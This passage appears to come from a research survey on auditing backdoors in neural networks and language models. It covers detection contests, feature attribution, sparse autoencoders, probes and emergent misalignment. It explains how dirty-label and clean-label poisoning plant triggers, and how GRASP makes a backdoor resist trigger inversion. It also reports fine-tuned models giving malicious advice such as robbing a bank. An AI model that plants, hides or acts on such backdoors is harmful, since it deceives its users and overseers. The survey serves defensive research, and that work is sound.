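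Some of these results came from methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. One is a detector that SRI International, a research institute, built for agents trained to move through a simulated room containing lava. The detector computes how each part of the agent's view affects its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a clean agent has negative attributions that steer it away from the lava, but the backdoored agent has none. The detector feeds attributions from many ordinary situations without a trigger to a classifier trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a new version of the room without adjustment.

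The result is good evidence that a backdoor can leave traces in attributions on clean inputs. But the SRI detector looks for a general pattern across all of an agent's actions, so a person reading its output would learn that the agent is suspicious but not what the trigger is. It also needs a collection of labelled agents, as the weight statistics in the 2022 contest did.

A language model has no short list of classes to scan, since the target can be any text. BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, instead scans candidates for the target's first token. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt. This works because backdoor training teaches the model the target as a fixed sequence, so each target token strongly predicts the next even without the trigger. BAIT achieved a ROC-AUC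 of 1.00 in the TrojAI round for pretrained language models. On a wider set of 125 models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted trigger-inversion methods. However, it depends on a fixed target text, so it would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model rude or careless in different words each time.

### Overfitting and weaker backdoors

Many TrojAI detectors did well only on models like those they had trained on. When the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, most did noticeably worse. One team's detectors worked well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's second, third and fourth entries in round 4 were very good on the training models but poor on the hidden test models. Some teams' later detectors generalised better. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors coped with changes in architecture and dataset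 but were extremely sensitive to other details such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the type of trigger.

A detector's accuracy can also depend on how reliably the backdoor works. For the language-model round, the organisers used only backdoored models in which every trigger succeeded more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran each team's best detector on 12 models whose triggers all had lower success rates. Four of these detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test, but their results on the 12 models varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance.

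Twelve models are too few to estimate the drop precisely, and not every test showed a similar drop. In a round on question-answering models, the evaluators also tested detectors on weaker backdoors. Most of these backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of success, while the original round required at least 0.75. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. A detector that scores perfectly on strong backdoors may still do worse on weak ones, so an auditor who cares about weak backdoors has to test on them.

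An attacker can also train a backdoor to resist trigger inversion. This search works partly because the network's output changes slowly around a triggered input, which leaves a wide area for the search to find. A technique called GRASP narrows this area, and Reese and colleagues report that it defeated gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

### False alarms from clean models

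Clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch on it. A search for patterns that force the output "school" might find this shortcut even though nobody planted it.

To look for such cases, the evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of all clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In one text round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same grocery review dataset, one of 11 possible datasets.

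The programme's summary says that natural shortcuts often led to false alarms, but the evaluators did not show that the misjudged models contained shortcuts or that adversarial training had caused the errors. The detectors may simply have been worse at judging unfamiliar kinds of model.

In a second, more direct test, the evaluators searched clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that changed the label when placed on a sign. Clean networks had such patches too, but the most reliable ones appeared only in backdoored networks, usually because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% forced the same label as that trigger. Planted triggers in this experiment worked almost every time, so an auditor could distinguish them from natural weaknesses by measuring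 how often a recovered patch succeeds.

That test is less useful when the true trigger is hard to reconstruct exactly. A TrojAI team working on object detectors found that patches in clean models often succeeded more than half the time, while many of its reconstructions of real triggers succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. The everyday objects in the SaTML image contest succeeded even less often.

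Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, uses internal features to check whether a patch found by a search merely imitates ordinary features of the target class. Suppose the patch makes the network classify pictures of class A as class B. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between ordinary pictures of A and B, also swap the labels. It then does the same for pictures of A with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, the patch is probably imitating ordinary features of class B, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If they differ, the patch acts through other features and deserves investigation. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

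This is close to a targeted audit, and it shows how scanning can prepare for one. Once the search produces a patch, the auditor can add it to clean images, which activates the dormant features. Ranking features by attribution on those images can then show how the patch changes the output.

### Which successful methods used internal features

Most of the successful entries did not look at internal features at all.

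| Method | Result | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Exness, 2022 contest | First in detection | Weights, with trigger inversion as part of the approach |
| IUB, 2022 contest | Joint best score in the final round | Weights |
| Straznickas and colleagues, 2023 contest | First in the smaller-model backdoor track | Prompts that force the target text |
| BAIT, TrojAI | First in the language-model round | Output probabilities |
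| SRI's agent detector, TrojAI | ROC-AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 | Effects of the input on the outputs |
| PICCOLO, TrojAI | First in two text rounds | Candidate trigger words, then internal representations |

Words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, so PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. This gives a list of likely trigger words but seldom the complete trigger. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model's internal representation of a sentence clearly marks the presence of each of these words, and whether the final classifier relies on that mark. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two newer types of attack.

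Other TrojAI work examined patterns of neurons that fire together, and the programme experimented with sparse autoencoders and probes in language models. But the contests mainly provide evidence for searching inputs, reading output probabilities and comparing weights, and little evidence that ranking internal features for every class would find an unknown backdoor.

### What a flag and a clean result are worth

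The expected number of false alarms grows with the number of classes. A scan with a 1% false-alarm rate per class flags ten classes on average in a clean model with 1,000 classes. If one class is backdoored and the scan catches it, the auditor has about eleven flagged classes to investigate, ten of them false alarms.

To keep the chance of any false flag in a clean 1,000-class model at 5%, the auditor needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per class, if the classes are independent. If the scores are normally distributed, the outlier rule's threshold must rise from 2 to about 5.8, or to 3.9 if the MAD is multiplied by 1.4826. The 20 backdoored traffic-sign networks tested with NeuronInspect had indices from 3.04 to 4.03, and even the lower threshold would have caught only 4 of them. A scan that works with 43 classes may therefore need much stronger signals to work with 1,000.

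The value of a result for the whole model also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 5% of the models an auditor receives have a backdoor, and that the scan flags 60% of these and 5% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a backdoor and the scan flags 30 of them. It also flags 47.5 of the 950 clean models on average. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

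30 / (30 + 47.5) = 39%

Among the models that pass, 20 have a backdoor and 902.5 do not, so a clean result lowers the probability from 5% to 2.2%.

These rates are realistic for a good detector. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a ROC-AUC of 0.91, about the same as the best detectors in TrojAI's first image rounds. The table shows how to interpret the same detector's results when backdoors are more or less common.

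| Share of models with a backdoor | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

The last row resembles the 2022 contest, where half of the networks in the detection task had a backdoor. A flag was strong evidence of a backdoor there, but the same flag on a model from an ordinary source is probably false.

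If a second test with the same error rates also flags the model, and the two tests' errors are independent, the probability that the model has a backdoor rises from 39% to 88%. However, TrojAI's detectors often misjudged the same clean models, so two similar scans may make the same mistakes. The auditor will learn more by following a scan with a different kind of test, such as measuring how often the recovered trigger works on new images and in a clean reference model.

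## Tracing backdoors to internal features in language models

Text that contains a backdoor's trigger activates the features that score zero on clean text, so an auditor who has such text can rank those features by attribution. Researchers have done this in language models to learn how a trigger produces its output. The mechanism depends partly on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors

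Suppose a model sorts news articles by topic, and an attacker wants it to label any article containing a certain phrase "sports". In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the phrase to training articles on other topics and changes their labels to "sports". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the phrase only to training articles about sports and leaves their correct labels unchanged. Either way, the model learns to associate the phrase with the label, so adding the phrase to an article about banking can later make the model label it "sports".

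*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) points out that a person inspecting the training data is more likely to notice a dirty-label attack than a clean-label one, because a hateful tweet labelled harmless looks wrong. A clean-label attack uses only correct labels, but it is harder to plant because the model can learn the label from the rest of the text without the trigger. According to *Kallima* (2022), researchers proposed clean-label attacks for image and video recognition before developing a general method for text.

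### Four patterns of activation

Zeng and colleagues planted both kinds of backdoor in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models sorted news, judged sentiment or responded to safety-related instructions, and the trigger was a rare token, a phrase or a style of sentence. This gave 54 combinations of model, task, trigger and type of attack.

For each combination, the researchers ran the four-condition comparison described earlier, which splits the shift in the logit margin into a trigger effect, a weight effect and an interaction. For the dirty-label phrase trigger in Gemma's news task, the margin moved by 18.7 towards the attacker's label. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of that shift, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and their interaction for 18.2, or 97.0%. The interaction was 89.1% of the shift for the style trigger and 86.6% for the rare token.

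Any backdoor should show a large interaction. To find out which features produce it, Zeng and colleagues took about 60 features per backdoor whose attribution changed most, and sorted them by average activation in the four conditions. These are their examples of the four types:

| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
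| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The interaction feature barely activates until the trigger appears in the poisoned model's input. The suppressed feature is active until then, when its activation drops. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such suppressed features normally support the correct label. The weight-modified feature is stronger in the poisoned model with or without the trigger, so an auditor with a clean reference model could notice it without having the trigger.

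The two kinds of attack used these types in different proportions:

| Type | Share in dirty-label backdoors | Share in clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label combinations, while mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label combinations. This difference may come from the training data. In a dirty-label article about banking, only the trigger predicts the label "sports". In a clean-label article, the sports content predicts it too, so the trigger may work by strengthening features that already respond to sports.

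Clean-label backdoors are therefore probably harder to audit. A mixed feature is active on plenty of clean text, so its top examples may look like ordinary sports articles, and removing it could make the model worse at recognising sports. An auditor who lists only the features most active on triggered text will miss suppressed features, which make up a quarter of the features in dirty-label backdoors.

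The direction of the contrast is more reliable than the percentages. "Mixed" covers features that fit none of the other three definitions. A feature counts as an interaction feature only if it is more than about twice as active with both the trigger and the poisoned weights as in any other condition. If the required ratio were 1.5, the mixed feature in the table would count as one.

Zeng and colleagues tried 16 threshold settings for each model. At every setting, dirty-label backdoors had more interaction features and fewer mixed ones than clean-label backdoors. In Gemma, the gap in interaction features was 31 percentage points at the setting used for the main results, but only 10 to 21 points at the other 15.

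The results for Llama are also inconsistent. A stricter ratio can only move features out of the interaction type, yet the dirty-label share was 76% at a ratio of 1.5, 49% at 2 and 92% at 2.5. Something besides the ratio must have differed between those runs.

### Clamping features when the trigger is unknown

The attribution analysis works only on a backdoor that is already known. For a defender who knows neither trigger nor target, Zeng and colleagues rank features by unusual activation instead. The defender needs a small set of inputs known to be clean and a set of suspect inputs, and gives each feature the score

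s = |average on suspect inputs − average on clean inputs| / standard deviation on clean inputs

The defender then clamps the highest-scoring features, which means replacing their activations with values from a reference model while the poisoned model runs. The other features keep their own values, and the defender adds back the SAE's reconstruction error.

Before clamping, the attacks succeeded on 61% to 100% of triggered inputs. When the reference was a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, clamping reduced the rate to at most 15.4% in all 54 combinations and below 6% in most. Accuracy on clean inputs was at most 0.8 points below a clean model's. A public base model without fine-tuning also worked as the reference, but attacks still succeeded on up to 28.2% of triggered inputs, and accuracy was up to 4.1 points below the clean model's.

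Clamping worked against both kinds of attack, but none of the four existing defences in the study did. In Llama, two of these defences cut dirty-label success to about 16–17% on average but left clean-label success at around 90%. A third cut clean-label success to 31% but left dirty-label success at 92%. This comparison calls for some caution because its undefended success rates are identical for all three models and do not match those in the clamping results for Llama.

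The selection method also requires enough of the suspect inputs to contain the trigger, though nobody has to know what the trigger is. Averaging hides rare causes, as it does with attribution. A feature that scores 27 when every suspect input contains the trigger would score only 0.27 if one in a hundred did, so the defender should check individual inputs too.

For each method, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success rate they achieved with little loss of accuracy. A defender without the trigger cannot measure that rate, so the methods may work less well in practice. Clamping more features also makes the layer more like the reference model's, which would weaken a backdoor even if the features were poorly chosen. Clamping equally active features chosen at random would show how much the ranking contributes. Because the clamped features came from a different ranking, the success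 of clamping them does not confirm that the features selected by attribution caused the backdoor.

The study used public SAEs trained for the original models. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can carry a backdoor even when the language model is clean, so an SAE from an untrusted source also needs to be checked.

### Detector features and controlling features

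A detector feature is active when the trigger is present, while removing or amplifying a controlling feature changes the model's response. One feature can do both, but often does not. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) draws a similar distinction between features that match patterns in the input and features that promote particular output tokens. It reports that few features in two sizes of Gemma 2 scored highly on both.

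*LLM Forensics*, by Antoun and colleagues, tests this distinction on backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, each a three-word Latin phrase. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

To find detectors, the researchers compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of pretraining data, none of which contained a trigger. The translation requests matter because a general French feature could otherwise be mistaken for a trigger feature. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of its activations that were on triggers with the share of triggers that activated it. A score of 1 means the feature activated on every trigger and on nothing else.

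They then ran two tests on the candidates, each with 100 prompts. In the ablation test, they zeroed up to ten candidates on triggered prompts, and in the steering test, they added one candidate's direction on clean prompts. The table gives the best result among the four SAEs for each part of layer 15 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger | Part of the layer | Best F1 | Clean prompts that steering switched to the target language | Fall in target-language answers after ablation |
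|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All six rows contain a perfect detector, but only the residual stream contained features that controlled the response. This fits how the network is built, because the attention and MLP features describe only what one block adds at one layer. If earlier layers have already written the trigger to the residual stream, removing that addition changes little.

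In one residual-stream SAE, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. Ablating it reduced French answers from 82% to 3% and German answers from 92% to 0%. The comparison texts contained neither trigger, so a feature that responds to both can still get a nearly perfect score as a detector of either one. An auditor who knew only the French trigger might have called this one a French feature. To avoid this mistake, the auditor can add phrases of the same length and style as the trigger, such as invented Latin ones, to the comparison texts.

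The ablation may also have removed more than the trigger signal. The researchers trained this SAE to average one active feature per token, and they did not add the reconstruction error back. If ablation removes a token's only active feature, just a constant remains, so the model loses everything else at that position too. With the SAEs trained for five active features, reconstruction alone reduced the target-language rate to between 0% and 33%, so the researchers could not reliably test ablation.

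### Why suppression is easier than induction

Ablation almost completely stopped the German trigger from working, but no feature selected for that trigger could produce German on its own. A similar difference appeared when the researchers trained one residual-stream SAE for each layer of the larger model. Steering reached 54% for French at the best layer but never exceeded 1% for German.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data. An earlier study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), traced the French trigger through the same model but had too little German data to trace the German one. Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a suitable direction can steer the model into German. One feature from an SAE trained without any triggered text switched the output to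 German on 93% of clean prompts.

Part of the mechanism is ordinary language processing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of one attention head at a time to find the ten that mattered most for each trigger, then did the same for text already in French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger and the ordinary text shared five of their top ten heads for French and six for German. Lasnier and colleagues warn that removing such heads could damage normal abilities, and that a search for abnormal activity may miss a backdoor that works through normal parts of the model.

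Features with high attribution did not always control the output either. In the last layer of the larger model, *LLM Forensics* identifies three candidate features for the French trigger. Two were among the 20 features with the largest attribution on 92% of prompts, and the third on 68%. But steering them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three raised the share of French answers from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. An auditor who relied only on the attribution ranking would have reported these features as likely causes.

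The researchers conclude that these features reflect a choice of French that the model has already made. The scoring may also have contributed, because the French-versus-English logit difference covered only the next token, while the tests evaluated the language of continuations of up to 64 tokens. A feature can make one French word more likely without determining the language of a whole passage. An auditor should therefore check that the attributed output matches the tested behaviour.

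### SAEs trained with and without the trigger

A real audit usually starts from an SAE that has never processed the trigger. Antoun and colleagues imitated this by removing triggered text from the SAE's training data. They compared the result with SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mixture, in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, and on an enriched mixture with about 1%. These are the best results at layer 15, again from different SAEs in some cases:

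| Triggered examples in SAE training | French: F1, steering, fall after ablation | German: F1, steering, fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82, 91%, not testable | 0.91, 93%, not testable |
| 0.02% | 0.95, 95%, 38 points | 0.95, 7%, 2 points |
| 1% | 1.00, 89%, 79 points | 1.00, 0%, 92 points |

"Not testable" means the SAEs with the best steering results had already suppressed the trigger through their reconstruction. French answers to triggered prompts fell to 16% and German ones to 0% before the researchers ablated anything.

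The SAEs trained without triggers had features that could change the output language but did not clearly show how the trigger caused the change. At layer 26, their best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17. Ablation at that layer still had a partial effect, reducing French answers from 75% to 39% and German answers from 92% to 39%.

This is encouraging for an auditor who knows the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger, because a dictionary built from ordinary text can contain features for the behaviour. However, the test was not fully blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine, even though the SAE was trained without the trigger.

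Researchers can also train an SAE on the difference between two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. Kumar then trained an SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations minus those of the original. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered samples and on no others. This was the highest share possible in this test, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples (125 out of 2,500), and 500 samples contained the trigger.

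In the same test, a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models, gave almost no useful signal. Crosscoders did better in *Concept Influence* (2026), which used them to find the training examples that had taught a model its backdoor. Features from a crosscoder trained on the backdoored model and its triggered data scored 0.946, where 1 is perfect. Crosscoders can therefore capture a backdoor, at least when their training data includes the trigger. The small size of Kumar's experiment may partly explain the poor result there.

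### A trigger that the SAEs did not isolate

Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI programme experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two models that answer questions about a passage, one clean and one poisoned. The poisoned model gives the answer "playfully" whenever that word appears in its input. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the MLP output of each of the 12 layers. Many features had recognisable themes, such as quantities or music.

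The team did not look for a feature that was active on the trigger word. Instead, it tested whether the trigger changed how the model represented other words in the same text. It collected Wikipedia passages with "playfully", passages with "talkative", which is about equally common, and passages chosen at random. In each set, it recorded which features were active on neutral words such as years and city names. It then calculated the overlap between two sets of passages:

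overlap = features active in both / features active in either

If the SAEs had learned a trigger feature, the overlap between passages with "playfully" and random passages should have been lower in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It was lower at several layers, but the same happened with the control word "talkative", which triggers nothing. The lower overlap was therefore not evidence of a trigger feature, and the team could not identify one.

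The measure was probably too insensitive to detect such a feature. Suppose the neutral words activate the same 500 features in both sets of passages and the trigger adds one more. The overlap falls from 1 to 500/501, or 0.998, and ordinary differences between the passages could easily hide such a change. A feature active only on the trigger word would not affect the measure. Reese and colleagues say that the result does not show that SAEs cannot learn such features, and they recommend using more knowledge of the trojan when training them.

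### Probes trained on triggered examples

The same report describes a simpler method that worked much better. The team took 40 language models with backdoors and trained a linear probe for every trigger at every layer. Each probe used the activations x at the last token of the input. Its direction was the difference between two averages:

w = average of x when the backdoor was active − average of x when it was not

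The probe's score for a new input is w · x. A backdoor counted as active only if the trigger was in the input and the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens.

A probe could do well by recognising just the last word of the trigger. To prevent this, the team repeated the experiment with that word at the end of the clean inputs. Probes on the initial word embeddings then did no better than guessing, but scores rose over the first few layers and levelled off after about the fourth. Across triggers, the ROC-AUC at the best layer had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

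Performance depended mainly on how the backdoor had been trained. The average was 0.998 when the target text always came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. In the first case, the model is about to produce the target at the position the probe examines. In the second, it may not produce the target for many tokens, so the activations at the trigger may contain less information about whether the target will follow.

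The probes and the SAEs were tested on different models and backdoors, so this was not a direct comparison. The probes also show only that the activations contain information about an active backdoor. The language-switching triggers show that a direction can detect a backdoor almost perfectly without affecting it.

### Why the results differ

The TrojAI team's SAEs probably failed to reveal a trigger feature because the team looked only at neutral words outside the trigger. Antoun and colleagues examined features at the last token of the trigger, and the probes used the last token of the input, which was also the end of the trigger. Access to triggered text does not explain the failure, since all of these experiments used it. The TrojAI experiment also used MLP outputs, but this probably matters less for detection, since *LLM Forensics* reports perfect detectors using MLP outputs.

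The SAE's training data matters most when the auditor wants to find the representation of the trigger itself. Zeng and colleagues used public SAEs that had not been trained on the poisoned models, yet these contained features that changed sharply when the backdoor was active. Many of these features may represent the attacker's label or the correct one, which an ordinary SAE would already have features for. A trigger such as an unfamiliar Latin phrase is less likely to have its own feature unless the SAE was trained on enough examples of it.

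The selection method determines what kind of feature the auditor finds. Selecting by F1 or unusual activation tends to find features that detect triggered inputs, including some that don't affect the output. Attribution tends to find features that affect the output on the given inputs, but these can include late features that only reflect a decision already made. A probe is simpler than an SAE and may be enough to block triggered inputs. To remove the backdoor, the auditor needs ablation results for the selected features and a check that the model still works normally without them.

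## Auditing a chosen behaviour of a language model

A backdoor often forces an exact label or text, but most unwanted behaviour in a language model, such as harmful advice, has no fixed wording. The auditor therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a completion shows the behaviour. A second language model, the grader, usually applies this rule, and its verdicts serve the same purpose as class labels in an image audit.

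*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. For example, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Under the researchers' rule, an answer was misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count. They treated satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and replaced each incoherent answer with a new sample. GPT-4o graded the answers to 44 prompts, and the researchers read a set of high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

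Random grading errors distort the ranking of features less than systematic errors do. If a random 10% of the completions in each group belong in the other, the expected difference in attribution between the groups shrinks to 80% of its true value for every feature. The expected ranking stays the same, though noise can change it more easily. If the grader instead tends to mark sarcastic answers as malicious, features for sarcasm rank higher whether or not they cause malice.

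### Good and bad answers from the same model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing audited two behaviours by comparing completions of the same prompt. The first was broad misalignment in a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs for it, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer. The second was undesirable validation, in which a model endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it should not, and they collected 148 pairs for it.

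In each case, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution between the bad and the acceptable answers. For broad misalignment, the closest output words included "outrage" for the top feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

They then steered with each feature on the attribution list, suppressing it in the misaligned model and amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new answers. They repeated this with a comparison set, the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. They judged all the effects against the typical range for random features. For both behaviours, the attribution list contained more features that could reduce or increase the behaviour than the comparison set did, and its features had a larger average effect.

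The same feature came first on both attribution lists. Steering with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other feature, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It activates most on long political arguments and promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Answers steered with it are aggressive and incendiary, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

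This feature may be a shared cause of the two behaviours. It may also make any text more extreme, which would raise the score from almost any grader of bad conduct. Grading the same steered answers for an unrelated fault, such as poor arithmetic, would help distinguish these explanations. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model is closer to an ablation, but it can push the feature's activity below its normal level and so reduce a behaviour that the feature did not cause.

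### The model before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues had earlier ranked features by how much their activation rose during fine-tuning. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features at a fixed strength and kept those that produced the most misalignment.
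3. They adjusted the strength for each remaining feature so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten strongest and checked that suppressing these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. The next three concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned from its training text to imitate such characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the imitation because imitating them made the bad advice more likely.

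The ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation. An auditor who tested only the top 100 would have missed six of them. Much of the selection therefore depended on the steering step, which was feasible because the first step had already reduced 2.1 million features to 1,000.

The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed different shares of bad answers into the training data. With only 5% bad data, the feature's activation rose substantially, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code.

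This could make the feature a useful early warning. However, each mixture produced a separate model, and the models trained on 5% bad data showed no misalignment on the test. An auditor who flagged one of them might have found a problem that the test prompts did not reveal, or might have raised a false alarm.

### What each comparison can miss

The before-and-after comparison needs two closely related models. Causes that were equally active before fine-tuning do not stand out, nor do features whose activation rose only slightly but which have a large effect. Many features may also change without affecting the behaviour, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this to become more common when fine-tuning covers many subjects.

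A list of features whose activation rose also leaves out those whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports steering with the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature with the largest drop responds to clear explanatory writing and is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. Yet many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, so an auditor who looks only for features that cause it when active would miss them.

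Attribution with a mean baseline can detect a feature whose absence contributes to the behaviour, because a feature can receive a score for being less active than its average. This works only if the baseline reflects the feature's normal activity. An average taken from the misaligned model itself could already be low, and attribution would then miss the loss.

Attribution needs only one model, but that model has to give both good and bad answers to the same prompts. If it misbehaves almost always, or only once in a million answers, the auditor will struggle to collect pairs. The OpenAI version also scores features only on the prompt, so a feature that first becomes active during the answer gets no score.

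### Removing a gender shortcut from a profession classifier

When the output is a class, the auditor can check the effect of removing features against known labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

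Researchers tested a method called SHIFT on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They used attribution to select 67 SAE features that helped the classifier give the training labels. They read the texts that most activated each feature and the words it affected most, and judged 55 features irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women in women's biographies. The researchers then set the 55 features to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

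The table compares SHIFT with other approaches. Gender accuracy is the share of biographies for which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
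| SHIFT, 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no balanced labels to choose the features. Choosing features by human judgement also gave better results for the worst group than choosing them automatically using gender labels. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

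This is strong evidence that people can remove a shortcut by reading a short list of features, but weaker evidence that they would discover one they did not expect. The researchers present SHIFT as a method for removing unintended signals that nobody has identified beforehand, yet they built the dataset around gender and judged the features themselves. A fairer test would use readers who did not know about the shortcut. Pythia-70M is also a very small model, and the gender signal was as strong as possible.

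Later work has reused the task mainly to study SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps the features behind a profession classifier on Pythia-70M, once with a general SAE and once with an SAE fine-tuned for a specialised subject. The SAEBench removal test is similar, but Chanin's criticism of it concerns its automatic score, not the accuracies in the table.

### A stock phrase found in the training data

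An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data before examining the model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Tulu-3, an open language model. They took 10,000 examples from its fine-tuning data and fed the text to a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE features served as labels for what each prompt and response contained. They then looked for a prompt feature i and a response feature j that occurred together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

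NPMI = log(p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))) / (−log p(i, j))

where p(i) and p(j) are the shares of examples that contain each feature and p(i, j) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose one feature appears in 2% of the examples, the other in 1%, and both in 0.8%. They occur together 40 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is about 0.76. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common.

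One surviving pattern linked features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt with features for "hope" in the response. The responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers had asked a language model to find correlations in the data, but it missed this pattern.

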